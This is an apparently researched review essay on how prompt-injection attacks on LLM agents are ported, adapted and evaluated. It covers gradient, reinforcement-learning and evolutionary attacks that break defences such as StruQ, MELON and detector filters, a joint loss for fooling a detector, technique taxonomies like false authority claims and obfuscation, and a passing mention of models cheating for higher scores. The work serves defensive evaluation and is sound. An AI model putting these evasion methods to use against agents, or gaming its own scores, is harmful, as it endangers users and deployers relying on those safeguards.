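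The same table shows why results copied from another paper need to be reported with their original conditions. Chen and colleagues write that all the optimisation-based attacks had query budgets equivalent to AutoInject's, which is 260 runs of the agent. But they took the GCG result from Hofer and colleagues, whose port evaluated 204,800 candidates per search. Each of those evaluations measures the probability of a chosen sentence, which takes much less compute than running an agent, so it is unclear what an equivalent budget would be.

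### Rebuilding an attack without its code

Nasr and colleagues had not released the code for their evolutionary search, so Chen and colleagues rebuilt it from the description in the paper's appendix.

The method is a form of *MAP-Elites*, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps different kinds of candidates. It sorts texts into a grid and keeps the best one in each cell, so a long text competes mainly with other long texts. In the rebuilt version, the grid has three levels of length and three levels of vocabulary variety. Each of five separate populations, or *islands*, has its own grid, for a total of 45 cells. In every round, a language model writes eight new candidates based on earlier attempts, and a second model scores them from 1 to 10.

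The appendix did not give the number of islands, the size of the grid or the starting population, so Chen and colleagues used common defaults from MAP-Elites research. They based the models' prompts on AutoInject's where the two methods were compatible. These choices were reasonable, but nobody outside Nasr's team can tell how close they are to the original attack.

Chen and colleagues also deliberately changed the conditions to put the two methods on an equal footing. One of the changes described earlier cut the budget from 800 queries to 260. With eight candidates per round, this reduces the search from 100 rounds to about 32, and from about 18 candidates for each of the 45 cells to fewer than six. A search that spreads its effort to preserve variety may need more rounds than that to benefit from the variety. A single island might have suited the smaller budget better.

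Chen and colleagues also tuned the methods unevenly. They left the rebuilt search untuned, following Nasr and colleagues, who had not tuned their settings. For AutoInject, they changed the training settings for the two small open models, including the number of training iterations and the penalty for moving away from the original model. They also tried four mutation rates for the random search, another baseline. The evolutionary search still did about as well as AutoInject on those two models, so with equal tuning it might have beaten AutoInject there.

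The rebuilt search only approximates the published procedure and deliberately runs under different conditions, and there are no published results that it should match. The comparison can still show whether AutoInject does better than an evolutionary search when both use a small model and 260 queries. It can't establish that AutoInject beats the attack that Nasr and colleagues published. Chen and colleagues appropriately call the rebuilt search "evolutionary search" in their table, which doesn't imply that it is the published attack.

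The evidence would have been much stronger if Chen and colleagues had first used their rebuilt search to reproduce one of the published results under the original conditions, with the large model, 800 queries and visible replies. Readers would then know that the copy worked, and the team could have changed the conditions one at a time to see which mattered. Jailbreak Foundry includes such a step for every attack it copies. A tester who moves an attack to an agent can do the same by first running the adapted version on the original chatbot task. If the original model is no longer available, an older open model from the same paper is often good enough.

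Even the original program may not reproduce its published score. Mehrotra and colleagues used the public version of PAIR as a baseline and got different success rates from those in the PAIR paper. A tester whose port doesn't match the published score should therefore run the original code, if it exists, on the same model and in the same week as the port. Changes to a commercial model since the paper appeared then won't affect the comparison.

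### What a report on a port should disclose

Readers need enough detail to decide whether a result is evidence about the published attack, the port or the target. A report should cover the following:

- *The source.* Give the version of the paper and code that the port follows. State which details came from the paper, which from the code, and which the tester had to guess.
- *The deviations.* List every change to the interface, models, settings and algorithm, with the reason for it. Include additions that seem harmless, such as extra retries.
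- *The models.* Name the exact model in each role. Chen and colleagues call AutoInject's attacker model Qwen2.5-1.5B in one place and Qwen2-1.5B in another, and these are different models.
- *The conditions.* Describe the target, the test cases, the judge, the success criterion, the number of attempts per case and the rule for combining them.
- *The budget.* Count calls to the target separately from calls to the attacker model and judge, and include the runs used to tune the port.
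- *The check against the original.* Report the published result, the port's result under the closest available conditions, the number of cases and the confidence intervals. For several attacks, give the mean absolute gap as well as the signed one.
- *The repairs.* State how often someone revised the port after seeing its score, what triggered each revision, and whether scores that were too high received the same scrutiny as scores that were too low.
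- *The failures.* Separate attempts that the target resisted from those in which the attacker model refused, the program crashed or the agent never read the text.

The attack's name in the results table should include the change whose omission would be most likely to mislead someone who reads only the table. For the port by Hofer and colleagues, that is probably the attacker model. For the search that Chen and colleagues rebuilt, it is the small model and the 260-query budget.

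## Does a faithful copy or a tailored attack give the better test?

A faithful copy of a published attack lets testers compare how well different systems resist a known method. But the people who build defences usually know the published attacks, and a defence that blocks a copy may fail once an attacker adjusts to it. Testing whether a system is robust therefore requires an adaptive attack, which makes that adjustment but is usually less faithful to the published method.

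The PIGuard filter blocked every standard AgentDojo injection, but *AutoDojo*'s optimiser succeeded against it in 28.0% of cases. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% with a search that also received the filter's verdict and confidence score. The studies used different attackers and test conditions, so these figures don't measure how much each extra piece of information helped. Still, a developer who had run only the standard injections would have thought the filter nearly perfect.

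### What each result supports

| Test | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful copy | The system is vulnerable to a method that anyone can look up | The system resisted this method under these conditions |
| Adaptive attack | An attacker with this knowledge and budget can break the system | This attacker did not find a way in |

If a faithful copy or a tailored attack fails, that does not show that the system is secure. Nasr and colleagues argue that the most an evaluation can show is that a serious attempt to break the defence failed.

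A faithful copy is better for comparing defences because each one faces the same procedure. A tester who tailors an attack to each defence may do a better job on one, which makes the other look stronger than it is. Even with a copy, one developer may have prepared for the attack when the other has not.

### Twelve defences that had looked strong

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences in a study released in October 2025 and published in 2026 at USENIX Security, a computer security conference. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

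All the attacks follow the loop described at the start, in which an attacker proposes texts, scores them, selects the best and updates the search. The team used four versions of it:

- *Gradient.* They ran GCG much as published, against one defence only.
- *Reinforcement learning.* An attacker model gets five tries per session and sees the target's reply and a score after each. It runs 32 sessions per case, and GRPO then updates its weights. The team chose a model without safety training, which should avoid the refusals that weakened GPT-5-mini in the TAP port.
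- *Evolutionary search.* One language model rewrites earlier candidates, and another returns a score and written comments.
- *People.* More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges built on AgentDojo. Shorter successful texts earned more points.

The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

| Defence | Method | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted outside text so that the model does not follow instructions in it | Above 95% |
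| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against known jailbreaks | 98% with reinforcement learning, 96% with gradients |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Flag suspicious text with a separate detector | Above 90% each |
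| PIGuard | Flags suspicious text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | Bypassed in every case, with over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Repeats the run without the user's request and looks for matching tool calls | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The 96% is also far higher than the 22% that AutoInject achieved against a model with the same defence, so AutoInject's result was not the limit of what an attacker could do. AutoInject used a smaller attacker model and fewer queries, and had no access to the agent's replies.

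Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, because an optimiser can learn to fool an automatic judge instead of the target.

### Why the earlier tests missed this

Many developers tested their defences on fixed collections of attacks written to break earlier models. Some also used such attacks to build the defence, so a good score may show only that the defence recognises its training examples. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

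Other developers had run an optimiser such as GCG or TAP with a small budget and without adapting it to the defence. If a filter rejects strange-looking text, for example, an optimiser that doesn't account for this will keep producing such text. The success rate is then low because the optimiser is searching for the wrong thing.

Training a model on a fixed set of attacks has a similar weakness. Research on image classifiers found that training on attacks gave lasting protection only when the training program kept generating new ones against the current model. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red follows this approach.

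But a lack of tailoring does not explain all the earlier results. In some cases, a strong search run directly against the defended system was apparently enough. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the attacks that worked on models with the three prompt-based defences and those that worked on the same models without them. GCG also broke RPO in 96% of cases with little change to the published algorithm.

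The most direct measurement comes from attacks on the MELON defence, where the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about it and 95% with full details. This is one defence on one model, Llama-3.3-70B, and other defences may depend more on secrecy. Still, the high success rate without that information suggests that a tester with little time should first run a strong optimiser on the whole defended system, and then study the defence for ways around it.

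### Adding the defence to the objective

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, show in more detail what tailoring involves. They tested eight defences on agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, with 100 cases from InjecAgent. They tested only six of the defences on the Llama agent because the other two did not suit its format.

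Ordinary GCG tries to make the agent start a particular tool call. When a detector screens the text first, the attacker has a second goal, which is to make the detector label the text harmless. Zhan and colleagues combined the two:

`L_joint = α × L_attack + (1 - α) × L_detect`

- `L_attack` is the usual GCG loss, which falls as the wanted tool call becomes more likely.
- `L_detect` is a loss that falls as the detector becomes more likely to label the text harmless.
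- `α` is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the two.

The combined loss works only if the agent and the detector divide text into the same tokens. If they don't, the program improves the text against the agent in one step and against the detector in the next. By the standard used earlier for TAP, this changes the algorithm, because the original GCG would rank the same candidates differently.

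The change let most attacks evade a detector that Protect AI had trained to recognise injections. The detector caught 61% of the original attacks on each agent, but only 1% of the optimised attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

To get past a filter that blocks garbled text, Zhan and colleagues needed a method that writes readable strings. They had trouble adapting the evolutionary AutoDAN, perhaps because an agent's input is much longer than a jailbreak prompt. A different method with the same name, which chooses tokens from left to right, worked well. Readers of a report that gives only the name "AutoDAN" would not know which of the two had failed.

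Every adaptive attack succeeded in more than half of the cases. Without any defence, the plain injections had succeeded in 56% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. One defence, further training on examples of resisted attacks, had cut the Vicuna rate to 12%.

The Llama results of 9% without a defence and more than 50% with one come from different attacks, so they do not show that the defences made the agent easier to attack. The first figure comes from plain instructions and the second from an optimiser with full access to the weights. To learn what a defence contributes, a tester has to run the same optimiser with the defence switched off. If it succeeded in 90% of cases without the defence and 55% with it, the defence would be far from secure, but it would still have stopped more than a third of the attacks that otherwise worked.

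Zhan and colleagues also did not measure how the defences affected normal use, so we can't tell from their results which defence is best overall. A detector that rejected every email would stop all attacks but make the agent useless. The 100 cases share only 16 user scenarios, so they are less varied than 100 separate scenarios would be.

### Adapting, or just trying again?

An adaptive attacker usually gets several attempts, and repetition raises the success rate even if the attacker learns nothing. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) is a benchmark in which a language model attacks other models over 15 rounds in 21 scenarios. The attacker sees the earlier replies and can change its approach, while the defending model treats each message as a new conversation.

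Attacks succeeded in 0% to 1% of runs in the first round, and in 8.3% to 19.0% over all 15 rounds. A test that stopped after one message would have missed nearly all the successful attacks.

It is less clear how much of the increase comes from adaptation. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, about 14% of 15-attempt runs would include at least one success, which is in the middle of the observed range. If the true first-round success rate was closer to zero, adaptation must have contributed more. Comparing the 15 connected rounds with 15 separate first attempts would measure its contribution.

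Using three leading models as attackers uncovered up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as using only the best one. A model that resists one adaptive attacker may therefore still be vulnerable to another with the same budget.

### Objections to adaptive tests

One objection is that few criminals would spend days of computing time on a single inbox, so a test that assumes they would may exaggerate the danger. Nasr and colleagues reply that they set out to learn whether a defence can be broken at all. They accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but only if that amount is beyond current technology. This standard excludes a defence that a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break in 24 hours.

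That is a fair standard for anyone who claims that a defence is secure. But for an owner deciding whether to deploy an agent, a defence may be worth having if it forces an attacker to make 800 test runs instead of sending one email. Reporting success rates at several budgets would help the owner more than reporting only the rate at the largest one. A large budget also doesn't make an attack tailored, since even an unmodified GCG run tries far more candidates than the evolutionary search.

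Adaptive testers also often know things that outsiders don't. Zhan and colleagues assumed full access to the agent and its defences, and Nasr and colleagues gave their search the detectors' confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues defend this with Kerckhoffs's principle. At least one defence, MELON, also failed without inside knowledge, with attacks succeeding 76% of the time. Their success rate against Model Armor, whose workings Google keeps private, was also above 90%. But the search still received that detector's scores, so the result does not represent an outsider who gets no response after a failed email.

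Human attacks are hard to repeat, because another group of 500 people would bring different skills and the original participants can't forget what they learned. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in 100%, with a scenario counted as a success if any one of them succeeded. The search therefore missed weaknesses that people could find, but the comparison doesn't show that a typical person did better than the search.

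Nasr and colleagues write that people succeeded even with limited information and feedback, but their appendix describes fairly generous conditions, in which participants knew the user's task and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers without a prize budget try to break their own defence by hand and publish the code in a form that others can easily attack.

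Finally, an adaptive test may use a defence in a setting its developers did not intend. A detector meant to be one of several layers will look worse when tested alone. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original evaluation where they could and added other benchmarks, so they warn against using their figures to compare defences. They accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks, but report that their own attacks also got past combinations of detectors.

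These objections limit what a high success rate means for a particular owner, but they don't make the original claims of near-zero attack success correct. If a developer says that a defence stops prompt injection, one attacker who repeatedly gets through refutes that claim. If the developer says only that the defence stops casual attackers, a faithful copy of a widely available attack is a reasonable test.

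### Results for current models

Developers now publish prompt-injection results in *system cards*, the documents that describe a new model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives results from two attackers.

In OpenAI's own test, based on GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI had trained Astra with the same approach, so part of the improvement may be specific to this kind of attacker.

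The other test used 1,810 attacks from public competitions that Gray Swan ran in early 2026. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra, with its safeguards on, and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test allows many attempts, but it replays selected texts that people wrote before Astra's release, so it is closer to a faithful copy than to an adaptive attack. Someone who used the same 15 attempts to adjust to Astra might do better.

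Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released in July, on a Gray Swan benchmark. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes attack success rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The rates for the previous model, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. In Anthropic's tests of browser agents, attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is a strong result, but zero successes in 129 independent trials would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

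These figures don't apply to Claude Opus 5.5, a later model. The best public evidence on the newer models comes from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the company launched in late 2026 and says it funds itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with a 2.3% success rate for attackers within 15 attacks, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. The article gives no separate injection figure for Opus 5.5, and the 4.1% it lists for that model measures how often the model cheated to get a better score.

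| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, with GPT-Red | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan attacks, in OpenAI's card | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan attacks, in OpenAI's card | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, in Anthropic's card | 15 | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, in Anthropic's card | 15 | 2.0% |
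| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 94.3% |

Nemotron is an open model from Nvidia. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that another open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a rate of 64.7% in the tracker. So the low rates of the leading closed models are weak evidence about agents built on other models.

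A newer model is not always harder to attack. OpenAI wrote in its November card for GPT-6.2, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that it adjusted the models' refusal boundaries after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. An owner should therefore repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

### Why the rates don't form a ranking

The rates above for GPT-5.6 Sol are 3.77% per query against GPT-Red, 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. The last two both allow 15 attempts with Gray Swan attacks. The most likely reason they differ is that the sets of attacks were different, though the model's version or settings could also have changed.

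That 7-point gap is slightly larger than the 6.5 points between Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0%. In relative terms, Astra's rate is more than four times Opus 5's, while Sol's two rates differ by only about a third. Opus 5 may well be more resistant than Astra, but the figures can't establish by how much, because the two did not face the same attacks.

The number of attempts also affects the success rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on this older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would have been about 38% and 99%. The lower observed rates suggest that some scenarios were much harder to break than others. A tester therefore can't reliably calculate a 15-attempt rate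 from a one-attempt rate, or the chance of breaking a scenario from OpenAI's average per query.

Results also depend on what the agent does. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat's coverage of the model's card. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, which safeguards lowered to 57.1%. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 was 8.3%. These figures can all be correct, but none is a general attack success rate for the model.

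Even a test that uses the same attackers on every model may not produce a stable ranking. Jain and colleagues found similar overall attack success rates for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, at 8.3% and 11.1%. But in one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time on Opus 4.6 and 7% on GPT-5.4. The published totals fit 15 runs per scenario for each model. If that is the number of runs, this scenario supplied 9 of the 26 successful attacks on Opus 4.6. Without it, the rates would be about 5.7% and 11.3%, and Opus 4.6 would look twice as resistant as GPT-5.4. Across all 21 scenarios, agreement between the rankings was only 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means that every scenario ranks the models in the same order.

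A company choosing between two models should test both on its own agent's tasks, using the same copied attacks and the same number of attempts. It should then give an adaptive attacker an equal budget against each model and compare the results scenario by scenario. If one model does better against the copied attacks and the other against the adaptive attacker, the adaptive result should count for more wherever a single successful attack would do serious harm.

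## Do many successful attacks reveal many weaknesses?

Developers often harden an agent by training its model on the attacks that succeeded against it, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red's attacks. How much this protects the agent depends on how the attacks work. A thousand successful injections might use hundreds of techniques or one technique in a thousand wordings, and the attack success rate would be the same.

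### Why an optimiser repeats itself

An optimiser rewarded only for success gets the same reward for the five-hundredth use of a trick as for the first use of a new one. Once a trick works, reinforcement learning makes the attacker model more likely to use it again. The model then tries fewer alternatives, so it is less likely to find a second trick.

Yin and colleagues saw an early form of this while developing PISmith. Against a strong defence, the attacker model overfitted to the few texts that happened to succeed. Its entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, collapsed before it had found anything widely useful. PISmith therefore adds an entropy bonus whenever entropy falls below a set level. When successes are rare, it also multiplies the advantage of a successful text, for example by a factor of up to five.

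Both changes help the attacker model find a trick that works and learn from it, but neither rewards it for finding a different one. The entropy bonus shrinks to its minimum once the average reward passes a threshold, which is when the model has a working trick to repeat. Amplifying the first successes may even narrow its range of attacks faster.

Wen and colleagues tried rewarding RL-Hammer for variety. They measured how many word sequences its texts shared, or the distance between the texts' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe what happened: the attacker model collected the reward by changing capital letters and wording, or by putting irrelevant text in front of the same trick. (This He is not the He who led the work on ASPIRE.)

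Such measures compare whole texts, and much of a text has nothing to do with its technique. Two injections that both claim the user's task is already finished may share almost no words, especially if they name different email addresses or account numbers. Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, also rewarded an attacker model for diversity, but diversity was so hard to measure that they printed sample attacks for readers to judge.

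### The larger collection gave the weaker defence

He and colleagues tested whether a more successful optimiser produces better training data. They ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B on 560 pairs from AgentDyn, each combining a user task with an attacker's goal, and kept every injection that worked during training. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282, although its settings let it try about 32,000 texts, compared with 16,000 for PISmith.

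They then retrained the model on each collection and attacked it on 40 AgentDojo cases with three methods not used in that training: a fixed attack that imitates the formatting of a conversation, TAP, and the genetic search of Nasr and colleagues. They repeated this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and with both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy recorded actions from runs without an attack.

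The table shows how many of 40 cases the most successful of the three attacks broke. The number in brackets is how many of 97 ordinary tasks the retrained agent completed when nobody attacked it. Before retraining, Qwen3-4B completed 60 of these tasks and Llama completed 39.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 (53) | 19 (59) | 8 (58) |
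| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 6 (48) | 5 (52) | 1 (57) |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 (29) | 11 (25) | 4 (34) |
| Llama, fine-tuning | 6 (15) | 8 (16) | 2 (29) |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but only the gap between 19 and 11 is large, and the other gaps are one or two cases. Even the 95% confidence intervals for 19 and 11 overlap (roughly 33% to 63% and 16% to 43%). The model trained on RL-Hammer's attacks also completed six fewer ordinary tasks, so some of its resistance may come from lost ability or general caution.

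The cases are also unusually hard for the defender. From each AgentDojo environment, He and colleagues chose ten cases in which simple fixed attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The results are therefore a stress test on known weak spots and do not estimate how often an agent would fail across AgentDojo.

The study is still good evidence that the number of successful attacks is a poor indicator of their value for training. Drawing on it, Zorz (2026) sensibly suggests in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that when a vendor says it tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks, buyers ask how many were really the same attack.

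### Was repetition the cause?

To measure repetition, He and colleagues needed a description of each attack that ignored its wording. A language model reads a successful injection and explains, without mentioning the particular task, how the text draws the agent away from the user's request. The program turns these explanations into embeddings and learns a *dictionary* of 32 basic techniques by solving:

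`minimise ½‖X - DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁`

- `X` holds the embeddings of the explanations.
- `D` holds the basic techniques.
- `Γ` records how much of each technique goes into each explanation.
- `α` penalises explanations that draw on many techniques at once.

For a new injection, the program finds the dictionary techniques that best reconstruct it, and a grader model rates how fully those techniques explain it. This rating, the *explainability score*, ranges from 0 for an unfamiliar injection to 1 for one the dictionary already covers.

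If an optimiser keeps discovering techniques, a dictionary built from its attacks should explain unseen attacks increasingly well. RL-Hammer's dictionary levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's dictionary stopped improving or got worse after the first 50 training steps.

That decline shows a weakness in the measure, because PISmith's collection only grew and so can't have lost any techniques. He and colleagues suggest that repeated attacks crowded rarer ones out of the dictionary, but they do not claim that repetition fully explains the weaker defence. They scored the dictionaries on only one family of unseen attacks and did not check the grader against human judgement.

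*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites more direct evidence from an experiment. Adding machine-written attacks that clustered around two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unseen kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### PIPETTE pays for new techniques

PIPETTE uses the explainability score as part of the attacker model's reward:

`r_cov = success × (1 - explainability score)`

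A successful text receives a reward of 1 minus the score for how well the dictionary explains it, so a score of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.1 and a score of 0.2 gives 0.8. A failed text receives nothing, however original it is. This reward has half the weight of the ordinary reward for success, so repeating a trick is still rewarded, but less than finding a new one. It also lets the attacker model learn when every text in a group succeeds, which a reward for success alone does not.

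The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps because the attacker model could otherwise find one unlisted trick and repeat it for the rest of training. The program also keeps the old entries, so the model can't earn the reward again by returning to an earlier trick.

Training on PIPETTE's attacks led to the fewest hijacked cases in all four setups. But PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and it drew 12 task pairs per step while the other two programs drew four. A fair test of the new reward would compare PIPETTE with and without that reward, keeping everything else the same.

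PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns from the attacks, training it to check before acting whether the data it has just read contains an instruction and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. A further reward favours individual tokens that the model would be more likely to write if told to ignore the injection than if told to follow it. Rewarding individual tokens is meant to keep the agent from abandoning the user's task whenever something looks suspicious.

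With the full method, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the 97 ordinary tasks and Llama 40, slightly more than before retraining. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against both. He and colleagues also ran the genetic search, with up to 248 attempts per case, on the 40 hard cases with three models:

| Model | Broken before PIPETTE | Broken after PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|
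| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

PIPETTE's defence reduced the number of attacked cases in which Qwen3.6-27B completed the user's task from 39 to 36 out of 40. The attacker model had only four billion parameters and no instructions aimed at this defence, so a stronger or better-informed attacker would probably succeed more often.

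### AutoPI works through a list

AutoPI, the program that Damianakis and Psounis describe, gets variety from a list of techniques written in advance, a taxonomy called PIAtlas that the same researchers published in *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026). PIAtlas sorts injections by how the attacker builds the text, regardless of the attacker's goal or where the text is planted. Its six classes cover emphasis and override of instructions, false signs of where the text came from, obfuscation, social pressure, fictional or role-play settings, and demands about the form of the reply. AutoPI's copy divides these into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

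For each test case, the full search has three phases:

1. *Seed.* AutoPI tries a fixed template, if the tester has one.
2. *Explore.* A language model writes one short injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques, using the definition in the taxonomy.
3. *Exploit.* The model rewrites each failed injection up to three times and keeps to the same sub-technique. A judge model says why the earlier version failed but does not suggest a repair.

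This allows 529 attempts, and the search stops at the first success. AutoPI trains no model, but it requires knowledge of the user's task and access to the agent's replies and tool calls. A second version skips the list and only rewrites the seed.

Damianakis and Psounis compared both versions with three other attackers on AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. The three were AutoDojo; Climbing the Hill, which trains an attacker model against increasingly resistant targets; and PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies before it attacks. The success rates are for roughly equal computation, including training, except that AutoDojo used about three times as much. The technique counts come from longer runs.

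| Attacker | Cases broken | Techniques that worked (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the seed | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, full search | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% (three environments only) | 21 |

Climbing the Hill broke the most cases, but its attacks were among the least varied, and more than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. The two versions of AutoPI show the trade-off most clearly because they share the same models and most of the same program. With 529 attempts each, the version that rewrites the seed broke 67.0% of cases using 20 techniques, while the full search broke 42.9% using 31.

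AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because the list that guides its search is also used to score it. To reduce the bias, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label every attacker's successes from the text alone. They also compared equal numbers of successes. With 98 successes each, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to 2.5 (22.9 against 20.4). On embedding distance, which does not use the list, AutoPI was slightly ahead with one embedding model and behind with another.

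The lead did not hold on the public competition's scenarios, where eight PIMiner successes covered about 17 techniques and eight AutoPI successes covered about nine. This is mainly because PIMiner combines around five techniques in each text, while AutoPI usually uses one or two. Against the more resistant Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI succeeded in six of 97 cases, while PIMiner and Climbing the Hill succeeded in five each. Damianakis and Psounis describe their advantage there as 20% to 50%, which is one or two cases.

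They have not trained a defender on AutoPI's attacks, so it is unknown whether the extra techniques would make an agent safer.

### Can a fixed list register a new technique?

AutoPI can produce attacks that its list does not describe. Only 73% of the successes from its exploring phase were labelled with the sub-technique the model had been asked for. But the labels come from the same list, so a new technique can only go unlabelled or receive the label of something similar. If an attack combines a new technique with a familiar one, its success is attributed to the familiar one.

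*SoK: PIAtlas* sorts another team's list of 35 techniques into its own classes. Some fit easily, but it assigns others to the "closest match" and notes that the meaning of one is unclear from the text. This is a reasonable way to organise past research, but it can hide what was new about an attack.

A coverage score also depends on the version of the list. AutoPI found 31 of 34 techniques, or 91%. If researchers added four techniques that AutoPI had not found, the same attacks would score 31 of 38, or 82%.

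PIPETTE's dictionary can help reveal new kinds of attack, because an attack that its entries don't account for gets a low score. However, it contains only what the optimiser has already found, so it can't show which known techniques are missing. A tester could find those gaps with a fixed list of known techniques, and have a person read the successful attacks that don't fit the list well.

An agent may be vulnerable to a technique that recorded no successes. AutoPI stops at its first success and tries most obfuscation techniques late, so it may never have reached some techniques in the cases where they would have worked.

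### What a port can lose

A ported attack can match the original's attack success rate (ASR), the usual check of fidelity, and still find fewer kinds of weakness. Suppose the original breaks 24 of 40 cases, eight with each of three techniques, and the port breaks 24 using only one of those techniques. Both have an ASR of 60%. If the owner then trains the agent to resist that technique, the port's ASR may fall to zero while the original still breaks 16 cases.

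Several common changes could narrow a port in this way. A tester might start from a single template, keep fewer candidates per round, or use an attacker model that refuses to write some kinds of text. In AutoPI's runs on the competition scenarios, the attacker model returned no usable text for 24% of the exploring and rewriting attempts because it declined some goals.

A tester who has the original program should label successful attacks from the original and the port by the same procedure, then compare an equal number from each. The report should list the techniques that worked, those the port tried without success and those it never tried. If the port finds fewer techniques than the original, its attacks are a poor basis for training a defence, even when the two success rates match.
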